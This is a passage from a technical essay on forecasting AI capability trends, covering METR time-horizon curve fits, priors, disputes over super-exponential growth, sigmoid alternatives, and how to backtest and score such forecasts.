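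This test is easier than forecasting a new family, because much of the family effect can be estimated from other models in the same family. The intervals also depend on the shared slopes being right and continuing to larger scales. Cai and colleagues leave slopes that differ between families to future work.

The formula can also largely determine a conclusion. Training compute is about 6·N·D, so with a fixed budget, log N and log D have a fixed sum. If b₃ is zero, ability is then linear in log N, and the best choice is always the largest or smallest model allowed. For 6.4 × 10^22 operations, the fitted law gives an optimum of 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, and 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. The second has about two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Each optimum is at a limit that Cai and colleagues set to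 stay within the range of their data. The Chinchilla law gives a balanced allocation because its two loss terms shrink at a diminishing rate. The contrast between skills may well be real, but the allocations are extreme because of the formula.

### When the measurement already contains the trend

A prior that links ability to compute is most useful when a model has few scores, but that is also when the prior's effect can be mistaken for evidence from the scores. Suppose the prior for a new model's ability rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around that line. Two new models have 10 and 100 times the compute of the last well-tested one. Based on their few scores alone, the estimated improvement is zero for both, with a standard error of 1. The prior then has 80% of the weight, and the estimated gains are 0.8 and 1.6 units. A plot of ability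 against compute would show steady progress that the scores do not support. The trend would also look more certain than it is, because the prior removes most of the noise and so keeps the points close to the line. If more scores reduced the standard error to 0.25, the prior's weight would fall to 20% and the estimated gains to 0.2 and 0.4 units.

Leaving compute and dates out of the measurement avoids this error, but it can make the relationship between ability and compute harder to estimate precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated that relationship only after their fit, using three families of Llama models with four models each. From the slopes, they estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimates across the families ranged from no change to fiftyfold. A joint fit could narrow that range by using information from other families, provided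 that the families share a slope.

Leaving the trend out of a measurement model can also bias its estimates. A prior that pulls every ability towards the same average would make the estimates too low for the newest models, which tend to have the highest abilities and the fewest scores. In the example above, if the new models had really improved by 1 and 2 units, a prior with the same standard deviation but centred on no improvement would reduce the estimates to 0.2 and 0.4.

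In a joint model, the slope relating ability to compute is a legitimate estimate, because the fit counts each score once. But a forecaster who treats the estimated abilities as new data and fits the slope again uses the prior twice, much as using the 196-day trend since 2019 as a prior for recent systems counted those systems twice. Before drawing a trend through the abilities, a forecaster can refit the measurement model without the link to compute and compare the two sets of estimates. If the estimates for the newest models change substantially, their place on the trend comes from the prior, and only more test results can confirm it.

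## Forecasting dates when the data do not settle the shape

To turn a capability trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a threshold and extends a curve until it reaches that threshold. For a distant threshold, the date depends mainly on how much probability the forecaster gives each possible curve shape, and those probabilities come mostly from argument.

### Four trajectories through METR's results

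A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, demonstrates the problem with time horizons. Where METR fits the horizons first and the trend afterwards, the post's author used a Bayesian version of IRT to estimate abilities, difficulties and the trend together. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random component for each task, so ability is on the scale of the logarithm of the horizon. The author fitted four shapes:

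| Shape | Ability at time t | Constants | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + b·t | 2 | exponential |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | 3 | faster than exponential |
| Power law | a + b·t^c | 3 | faster than exponential if c > 1, slower if c < 1 |
| Saturating | an S-shaped curve | 4 | levels off |

All four curves fit about equally well. Their leave-one-out log scores, summed over all observations, differ by at most about 6 points, and their Brier scores are nearly identical. It would be a mistake to convert the 6-point gap into odds of 400 to 1 for the best curve, because the scores have sampling errors and leaving out single observations mostly tests interpolation. Adding METR's older measurements reduced the largest gap to about 3 points.

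The forecasts differ much more. The table gives 95% intervals for the date when the 50% horizon reaches one month and the date when it reaches 125 years. The author uses the 125-year threshold to stand for the full automation of coding.

| Shape | One month | 125 years | Mean date for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 | Jul 2032 |
| Quadratic | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 | Dec 2029 |
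| Power law | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 | Jun 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none |

The mean dates under the linear and quadratic shapes are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The power law's exponent came out above 1, which rules out only the gradual kind of slowdown that a power law can represent. Another kind of slowdown is still possible, because the saturating curve fits just as well.

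The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the fit treats the human task times as exact. The fit also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch in that relationship.

Disagreements about measurement affected the dates less than the choice of shape did. The author calculated the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task of a given length, including unusually hard ones, and found it to be about a tenth of the horizon for a task of average difficulty. METR staff disputed this in the comments. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the two methods gave about 5 and 110 minutes, and METR's own estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the random component included errors in the human times, since METR has timed people on only about 5 of its 30 longest tasks and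 estimated the rest. Switching between the two definitions moves the 125-year date by only 10 to 20 months, because a tenfold difference in level is just over three doublings.

### Recognising a date that comes from the prior

The author also tried a trend with a *finite-time singularity*, a date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the measurements contained almost no information about it.

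Suppose, for example, that the horizon now doubles three times a year and that the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. The horizon has then doubled 5.05 times in the past two years if the singularity is five years away, and 5.47 times if it is ten years away. The implied horizons two years ago differ by a factor of 1.3, which is less than METR's typical error bars of a factor of two in each direction.

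A forecaster can detect this problem by comparing the widths of the prior and posterior. If the prior for the singularity date has a standard deviation of 4 years and the posterior 3.9, the data have contributed only about 5% as much information as the prior. The forecaster can also shift the prior and refit. Here, centring the prior five years later would move the posterior about 4.8 years later. Publishing only the posterior would make the date appear to be estimated from data when it comes mostly from the prior.

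### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends faster-than-exponential growth on conceptual grounds. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) simulates when AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. The simulation starts from METR's trend and adjusts it for slower growth in compute and for AI that speeds up AI research. It also makes each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, because AI systems should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Their horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches.

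One of the group's forecasters gave a further reason in a discussion under *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a series of posts by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. A ten-hour programming task often needs more planning and error correction than a one-hour task, but someone who can make steady progress on a problem for a million years needs hardly any new skills to continue for ten million. If later doublings of task length require less new skill, they should take less time.

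Hilton accepts that growth may eventually speed up as AI contributes to AI research, but he objects to inferring an accelerating curve from the present measurements and would give such a fit less than about 5% of the weight. He attributes the faster recent trend to the introduction of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers started with little compute for this training and could increase it quickly, but that growth has to slow once the training costs about as much as older methods. He also expects that training a system for tasks twice as long takes about twice as much compute, because the system gets feedback half as often. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons.

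His alternative is to fit a straight line on the logarithmic scale to a period about as long as the forecast. With METR's January 2026 estimates, a one-year forecast would use a doubling time near 89 days and a five-year forecast one near 196 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, the slower rate gives about 1.7 working years after five years, while the faster rate would give about 4,000 working years.

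The AI Futures forecaster mostly agreed with Hilton about the data and said the data hardly distinguish the two hypotheses. The two still disagree about skills and infinite horizons. Hilton doubts that any skill suffices for projects of every length, because combining ten intricate million-year projects into one is harder than completing them separately. He also argues that an infinite horizon requires perfect reliability. A system that completes 99% of million-year tasks would complete 69 in a row only about half the time, so its 50% horizon would be finite.

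The AI Futures forecaster called this the main argument against a singularity, but he found it hard to believe that the most capable system possible would almost always fail at some sufficiently long task. A horizon defined relative to human performance could be infinite even if METR's horizon, which depends on the system's own success rate, is finite.

### The conceptual argument as a prior

The AI Futures simulation represents the disagreement with a parameter called the *doubling difficulty growth factor*. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less progress than the one before. METR pointed out in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that changing this value can move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on the parameter.

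The table applies the factor directly to calendar time, which is simpler than the AI Futures simulation. It starts at 320 minutes and counts 2,000 hours as a working year. The first doubling takes 4.3 months, which is the estimate for the linear trend in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

| Factor | Years to a 125-year horizon | Years to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 8.1 | never |
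| 1.00 | 5.6 | never |
| 0.95 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.85 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

A forecaster who finds the conceptual argument convincing could centre the prior for the factor on 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the measurements alone gave 0.95 with a standard error of 0.10, the prior strength λ, as used earlier, would be 4, so the prior would count four times as much as the data. The estimate would then be 0.91, and the horizon would reach 125 years in 3.1 years. A sceptic with an equally strong prior centred on 1.00 would get an estimate of 0.99 and reach that horizon in 5.2 years. If the first forecaster widened the standard deviation to 0.20, λ would fall to 0.25, the estimate would be 0.94, and the time would be 3.7 years.

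Stating the prior this way separates the question of whether growth must eventually exceed an exponential from the question of when it will. A reader who agrees that it must, but doubts that it will before the horizon reaches 125 years, can keep the factor near 1 over this range and let it fall later. AI Futures once included a similar option, with exponential growth up to a certain point.

### Growth derived from errors per step

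A theory of how AI systems fail at long tasks would give a prior a firmer basis. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a task is a sequence of steps, each with the same probability p of success, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p^H, so the length at which the success rate equals s is

H = ln s / ln p

With s = 50%, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.9% extends the horizon to 693. Scores on a single-step benchmark would show diminishing returns while the horizon grew tenfold.

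For small errors, the horizon H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, C^(-b), and compute grows exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially. Its doubling time is compute's doubling time divided by b. Compute that doubles every six months would double the horizon every six months if b = 1 and every twelve if b = 0.5. The theory therefore favours a straight line on the logarithmic scale only while compute keeps growing at the same rate.

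Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, lets the risk change during a task. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step, given success so far. He writes this as exp(−S), where S is the sum of the steps' *surprisals*, the negative logarithms of those probabilities. He then assumes that S grows roughly as a power of task length. Without the noise, this gives

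p(success) = exp(−c·t^α)

where c depends on the system and the task. If α = 1, every step is equally risky, as in the simpler theory. If α is below 1, the risk per step falls as the task goes on.

The formula could explain METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by 0.32^(1/α), so the ratio between them is constant if α is the same for every system. METR estimates an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours and a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies an α of about 0.5. However, METR reads both horizons from one two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements.

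The errors in METR's curve followed a pattern shared by similar AI systems. Ududec's fit removed that pattern but left one among tasks, and he did not derive a growth rate. Hilton proposes a different mechanism, that long tasks are hard because they are more likely to contain one very hard part. That theory predicts a slope β of about 1 in METR's curve, and METR's fits for AI systems range from 0.71 to 1.13. Success rates on existing tasks therefore do not establish which mechanism is right.

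Even so, the formula clarifies the dispute about infinite horizons. The 50% horizon is infinite only if the total surprisal stays below 0.69 however long the task is. With any fixed α above zero, the total eventually exceeds that level. AI Futures' argument therefore requires systems whose risk per step falls quickly enough for the total to converge, perhaps because they catch their earlier mistakes. Hilton rules this out by assuming that a long task is a row of independent tasks.

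The horizon could also grow faster than exponentially, while remaining finite, if α fell from one generation to the next. Halving c multiplies the horizon by 4 when α = 0.5 and by 16 when α = 0.25. Measurements of α in successive systems would therefore be evidence about acceleration, if the test suite had enough tasks to measure success at several task lengths.

### Exponential and hyperbolic refits

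Some forecasters have looked for a singularity directly in the measurements. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, claimed to find one. Another user found a large error in the calculation and showed in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential* that the exponential trend fitted better. The original author acknowledged the error and withdrew the claim of experimental support.

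Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more systematic comparison, fitting eight curves to METR's horizons and to three other measures from 2022 or later. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, added one observation and repeated the process. It then removed observations to see whether a different curve would score best.

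Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line was best for the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

This result supports Hilton's explanation of the acceleration, but it doesn't confirm the slowdown he expects, because the steeper line had not yet levelled off. Several accelerating curves predicted well on each measure, so Epoch's researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. Six months is also too short to distinguish the shapes, because a straight line and a hyperbola can agree over that period even if the hyperbola becomes infinite a few years later.

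### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, defend the opposite structure. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a sigmoid would put it far in the future.

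Ge and colleagues also proposed a theory in which capability is the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, each with its own sigmoid. In their account, progress in base models slowed, and reasoning then kept capability growing. On this view, the exponential trend has lasted because breakthroughs happened to arrive in time, and it will end if the next one does not. This is a reasonable basis for giving a plateau some prior weight. They say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to establish a forecast of their own. A version for the ICML conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

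The comparison of fits adds little to the argument because the table shows each curve's mean squared error on the same horizons used to fit it.

| Curve | Fitted to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | horizons | 27 |
| Two technologies, sigmoids | successes and failures | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two technologies, splines | successes and failures | 512 |
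| Two technologies, exponentials | successes and failures | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid was fitted to minimise this squared error in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the strongest systems, because a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts 6,400 times as much as a 10% error on a 2-minute horizon. The choice of what to fit can matter more than the shape of the curve. The version with two exponentials could have matched METR's error of 340, because it includes METR's curve as a limiting case, but its error is more than eight times as large.

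The sigmoids also have more constants. METR's line has two, the single sigmoid has three and the two-technology version has six, with only 15 systems to fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both the extra constants and the unfair comparison, and say that later data should decide.

Later data count against the single sigmoid. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which came two months before GPT-5's release. If the curve passes near GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling must be below twice that horizon. METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, so the ceiling would be at most about seven hours on the newer task suite. Five of the six estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in the previous section are higher, but METR's interval for that model extends down to 5 hours, so this one system does not refute the curve.

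The two-technology version is harder to test. It puts the inflection for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so measurements before then can't distinguish the two forecasts. Later measurements may not either, because METR's tasks barely reach the horizons at which the curves separate. A forecaster can therefore give less weight to a plateau at a horizon of a few hours and still give substantial weight to a higher one.

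### A straight line on another scale

Ho and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on a broader set of tests. They extended its trend of 0.55 units a year in a straight line and forecast about 4.4 units for October 2028. Three more years at that rate would add as much capability as three jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks counted around the clock. Other forecasts use working hours, so comparing them in weeks could give an answer that is wrong by a factor of four.

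The straight line is again an assumption about the trend's shape. If the faster rate after April 2024, 0.69 units a year, continued for the same three years, the index would be about 0.4 units higher and the corresponding horizon nearly five times as long. Converting the index to a horizon adds further uncertainty, because it extends a relationship observed at horizons of minutes and hours to horizons of months.

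### Reporting the forecast

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, reports dates for several thresholds, from a working day to a working year. It fits one line to systems since 2019 and another to systems since 2023. It gives ranges from resampling the systems, and states that these omit the uncertainty in METR's tasks and apply only if the trend continues. Comparing the two lines shows how much the starting date matters, but both assume exponential growth.

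A fuller report would give a date and a weight for each shape. The next table does this for a 125-year horizon, using approximate probabilities from the intervals in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The weight on accelerating growth is split equally between the quadratic and the power law.

| Weights: linear / accelerating / saturating | Probability by end of 2030 | Probability by end of 2032 |
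|---|---|---|
| 75% / 5% / 20% | 5% | 65% |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 40% | 70% |
| 20% / 70% / 10% | 55% | 85% |

Depending on the weights, the 2030 probability ranges from 5% to 55%, although every row uses the same fits. Model averaging would combine each row into one distribution, but a single median would hide both the disagreement and the probability that the horizon never reaches the threshold. The report should state that probability separately.

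Forecasters also have to allow for factors the model leaves out. Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved his median from the simulation's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the simulation and shortages of training data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* publishes both dates, so readers can separate the simulation's result from his judgment.

The report should also state which observations would change the weights, and by how much. In November 2027, the mean quadratic forecast is a horizon of one working month (167 hours), while the linear trend, ten months behind, is at about 33 hours. If the measurement and forecast errors together had a standard deviation of one doubling, a result of 167 hours would favour the quadratic over the linear trend by about 15 to 1. With a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the ratio would be only about 3 to 1, which would raise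 a 5% weight on the quadratic to about 15% and a 50% weight to about 77%.

Such a test needs tasks much longer than METR's present ones, with reliable estimates of how long they take humans. METR's note warns that a consistent error in the estimated times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. It also isn't clear what a horizon of years would mean, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most long projects involve working with other people.

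Mathematics may provide evidence sooner. Hilton wrote in 2026 that horizons in mathematics appeared to have grown faster than exponentially, which surprised him. He cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says AI had been advancing each year to problems that take people about ten times longer, from five seconds for grade-school problems to about 100 minutes for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Based on that trend, Brown did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems, until perhaps 2028, but he says it did so much sooner.

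Hilton says strong support for this apparent break would be substantial evidence against his earlier argument. He first wants a study that accounts for the compute spent on each problem, failed attempts and the choice of human experts. Announced solutions overrepresent problems that happened to suit AI, so the break may partly reflect which results people heard about. A forecaster who now favours a straight line could decide in advance how much to change the weights in response to such a study.

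## Testing the forecasts against later results

A *backtest* fits a forecasting method to data up to a past cutoff and scores its forecasts against later results. This gives evidence about the method without waiting several years, but small design choices can make a poor method look good.

### How to run a backtest

A sound backtest repeats five steps:

1. Freeze the data at a past cutoff. Keep only the systems released by then, with their scores as published at the time.
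2. Fit every method to those data. Choose the structure, the kernel and the prior strength by a rule that uses no later information.
3. Forecast several distances ahead, such as six months, one year and two years, with a full predictive distribution for each.
4. Score the forecasts against the later results.
5. Move the cutoff forward and repeat.

Each fit can use all the data up to its cutoff or only a recent window of fixed length. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, uses all the data, partly because some of its series are short. Capability series can also be short, which is a reason to use all the data for them too.

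Scores should be averaged separately for each forecast horizon, because errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts about simulated worlds, the average error was 4.8 times as high at 210 turns ahead as at 30. It is also easier to score forecasts of the capability level on a fixed date than forecasts of when models will reach a threshold. A forecast that models will reach a threshold in 2040 may stay ungraded until then, but the trend curve used to make it also implies a level for next year.

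Freezing the scores matters because measurements change after publication. For example, METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and corrected its curve fits in March. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven systems on the old and new suites. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that estimate is right, a correct forecast of five doublings on the old scale would look too low by about one doubling when graded on the new scale. A method fitted to the revised scores would avoid this error only by using a scale that didn't exist at the cutoff.

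### Random splits, overlapping forecasts and hindsight

Many machine-learning tests hold out a random subset of the data. For a trend, this mostly tests interpolation, as leave-one-out cross-validation does. In the first section's example, the high-floor and low-floor curves differ by less than 0.04 everywhere between C = 1 and C = 100. Random splits of runs in that range would give both curves nearly the same score, although their forecasts for C = 10^6 differ by 0.15.

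Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, show that ignoring dates makes predictions less accurate in a related setting. They tested 19 fixed language models on questions from different years. A model's score on the latest year's questions predicted its score on the next year's about a third more accurately than its average over all earlier years did. Random splits can also make a method's intervals look more reliable than they are. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports larger gains from adjusting intervals under a random split than under a chronological one, probably because the random split interleaved the adjustment and test periods. Nguyen and Fithian's cross-validation held out families of tasks, so it tests predictions for new tasks, not new systems.

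Even with a chronological split, forecasts can greatly outnumber the independent tests they provide. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses 48 cutoffs, one week apart, and forecasts the 30 days after each one for 38 houses, which gives 54,720 forecasts per method. But the 359-day test period holds only about twelve separate 30-day windows, and the houses share a city and its weather.

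Overlapping forecasts of a capability trend provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Suppose a forecaster makes nine one-year forecasts, one each quarter. Neighbouring forecasts share nine months of the period they predict. If the errors come from independent surprises in each quarter, the average of the nine is only as precise as the average of 2.6 independent forecasts. A significance test that treats all nine as independent would overstate the evidence.

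A tester can guard against this by deciding in advance how large a difference would count. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) tested forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity. Across 14 cutoffs, pretrained models had errors 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points lower than the baselines'. The preregistered plan treated any difference below about 3 points as undetermined, so all six comparisons counted as undetermined, although four had p-values below 0.05.

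Hindsight can also enter through the choice of structure. In Epoch AI's 2026 comparison, the structure that did best used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which nobody could have specified before reasoning models appeared in 2024. NSL-PFN's hand-tuned simulator may have introduced hindsight in a similar way.

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) finds that testing a pretrained forecaster on later data ensures that it hasn't seen the answers, but it may still have trained on many similar series. The advantage from familiar series was large enough to change the ranking of methods. Training on later data can also reduce accuracy. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared monthly forecasts from models trained on data available at the time with forecasts from models trained on data up to two years later. The models trained on later data were less accurate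 in 19 of 20 comparisons. Because hindsight can raise or lower accuracy, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The log score depends only on the probability density at the value that occurred. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most z, y is the actual result, and 1[z ≥ y] equals one when z is at least y and zero otherwise. The CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a perfect forecast's, summed over all values, so a lower score is better. It has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error. A tester can therefore use it to score a straight-line forecast without an interval. The log score of such a forecast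 would be infinitely bad unless the forecast were exactly right.

The table shows both scores for normal forecasts of a time horizon, measured in doublings, when the result equals the central forecast and when it is one doubling away.

| Standard deviation | Log score, no miss | CRPS, no miss | Log score, miss of 1 | CRPS, miss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.06 | −7.53 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −2.23 | 0.73 |
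| 1 | −0.92 | 0.23 | −1.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −1.61 | 0.47 | −1.74 | 0.66 |

Both scores favor a narrow forecast when it is right and a standard deviation of 1 when the miss is 1. They differ mainly in the top row, where the narrow forecast's log score is very poor but its CRPS stays below the size of the miss. With only a few results, one bad miss can therefore decide a ranking by log score. Such a heavy penalty is appropriate if overconfidence would be harmful, but it makes the ranking unstable, so both scores are worth reporting.

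A *calibration plot* shows whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For each result y, the tester calculates F(y), the share of the forecast distribution below y. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the histogram of these shares is flat between 0 and 1. Peaks at both ends mean the distributions are too narrow, a peak in the middle means they are too wide, and a peak at one end means the forecasts are consistently too low or too high.

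A calibration plot that combines all forecast horizons can hide errors. A method whose intervals are too narrow at six months and too wide at two years may look calibrated overall. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found that adjusting the intervals removed the pooled error, but errors at different horizons still cancelled out. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) therefore plots calibration separately for short and long horizons.

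Such plots also need many results. If a method's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, three independent outcomes will all fall inside them about a third of the time. With ten outcomes, nine or more will fall inside about 15% of the time. The time-horizon series allows at most three non-overlapping two-year tests, so it can reveal severe overconfidence but cannot confirm good calibration.

### What a hybrid has to beat

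A hybrid of a structured prior and a flexible fit has to beat three alternatives on the same targets: the structure alone, the flexible fit alone, and a straight line, usually on a logarithmic scale.

If the hybrid beats the flexible fit, the structure helped, but the structure alone might have done better. In the delivery-routing test in the section on Gaussian processes, for example, the hybrid beat the plain Gaussian process but not the exponential curve. A hybrid that beats the structure alone shows that the correction helped, though a simpler correction might have been enough. On the recommendation model DLRM, the Gaussian process that Wesanekar and colleagues used was barely more accurate than a linear regression.

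A straight line is a strong baseline because capability series are short. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models when they chose an exponential trend, which is a straight line on a log scale, and they expected curves with more constants to overfit. Their trend fitted with an R² of at least 0.96. A high R² on past data is no evidence that the trend will continue, but it leaves little room for a more complicated curve to fit those data better. Repeating the latest score is harder to justify as a baseline at the frontier, where scores keep rising.

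The competing models also need fair intervals. In the carbon-intensity test, the pretrained models had a better CRPS than a standard statistical model, but the researchers note that the gap may partly reflect that model's intervals, which they constructed from a Gaussian assumption. Comparing a hybrid with a straight line has the same problem if the line's interval accounts only for sampling error. Adding a simple allowance for changes in slope, estimated from data before the cutoff, would make the comparison fairer.

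### Epoch's backtest on BIG-Bench and MMLU

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) is an early backtest on capability data. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The scores come from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks.

The researchers used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and amount of training data. To compare models with different proportions of size and data, they converted each loss into "scaled compute", the compute an optimally trained model would need to reach that loss. They held out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted an S-shaped curve from scaled compute to benchmark scores on the remaining models, and used the curve to predict the held-out models' scores.

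Forecasts of performance on the benchmarks as a whole had an average error of 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute, and the error grew with larger increases. Individual BIG-Bench tasks were much less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had far larger ones, especially multiple-choice tasks. The predictions still beat chance and a baseline that used each task's average score.

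Averaging explains part of the difference. If twenty tasks had independent errors of 15 points each, the error of their average would be only 3.4 points. Errors that all the tasks share, such as a mistake in the estimated loss, do not cancel. A forecaster predicting when models will acquire one particular skill therefore can't expect the accuracy of an aggregate forecast.

The researchers also could not predict a later steep rise when the models used to fit the curve all scored poorly. The cutoff was a level of compute, not a date, so the fit could include small models released after some of the larger ones it predicted. The backtest is good evidence that an S-shaped structure can work over one order of magnitude, but it included no flexible correction and its baselines were easy to beat.

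### Six methods for forecasting agents

A 2025 comparison added release date as a predictor and backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others worked in two steps, first predicting a general measure of ability and then using it to predict the benchmark score. That measure was either the main pattern shared by several benchmarks or an Elo rating, which summarises human votes between pairs of models. The researchers then used the two-step method based on release date and Elo rating to forecast the benchmark scores of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools over many steps.

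They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and that agents with a simple, general-purpose set-up would score 54%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

By December 2025 the best score was about 81%, so the upper forecast was about 6 points too high. That score doesn't test the lower forecast, which has to be compared with results from a similarly simple set-up.

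Flaws in the benchmark make even this grade uncertain. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that failed these problems and solved all the others would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. If the forecast is taken to apply only to the other 418 problems, it corresponds to 73% of the full set, which makes it too low instead of too high. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination has the opposite effect, since part of the 81% may come from memory.

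The choice of ceiling affects both the curve and the grade. An S-shaped curve that approaches 100% will overshoot if the highest attainable score is 84%, and a Gaussian-process correction fitted to early scores would not reflect that limit. Better information about the test could fix the error, but more scores would help little until they approached the ceiling.

The replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, gave forecasters little more time. OpenAI reports that the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That increase covers most of the benchmark's useful range, so the benchmark can't support even a single one-year backtest. OpenAI has since audited it for flaws too.

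A forecast for one date on one benchmark also provides only one result, which is almost no evidence about calibration. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers more measures. It grades *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario based largely on its authors' judgment, and estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change expected after one year would take about 18 months. The group graded its own scenario. Many of the measures also depend on the same underlying progress, so together they are closer to one result than to many.

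### Attainable performance over time

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on thousands of models instead of dozens. They wanted to know what score a developer could attain with a given amount of pretraining compute, after the further training that turns the raw model into a product. They estimated the *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed.

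Zhang and colleagues divided models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the 98% boundary on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. They used a slightly smoothed version of the *pinball loss*. For a boundary q and a score y, the unsmoothed loss is 0.98·(y − q) if the score is above the boundary and 0.02·(q − y) if it is below. Its average is lowest when q is the true 98% boundary. (The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all possible percentages.) They also measured *coverage error*, the gap between 98% and the share of models at or below the boundary.

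| Boundary | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 3.60% |
| Separate constants by compute range | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 2.81% |
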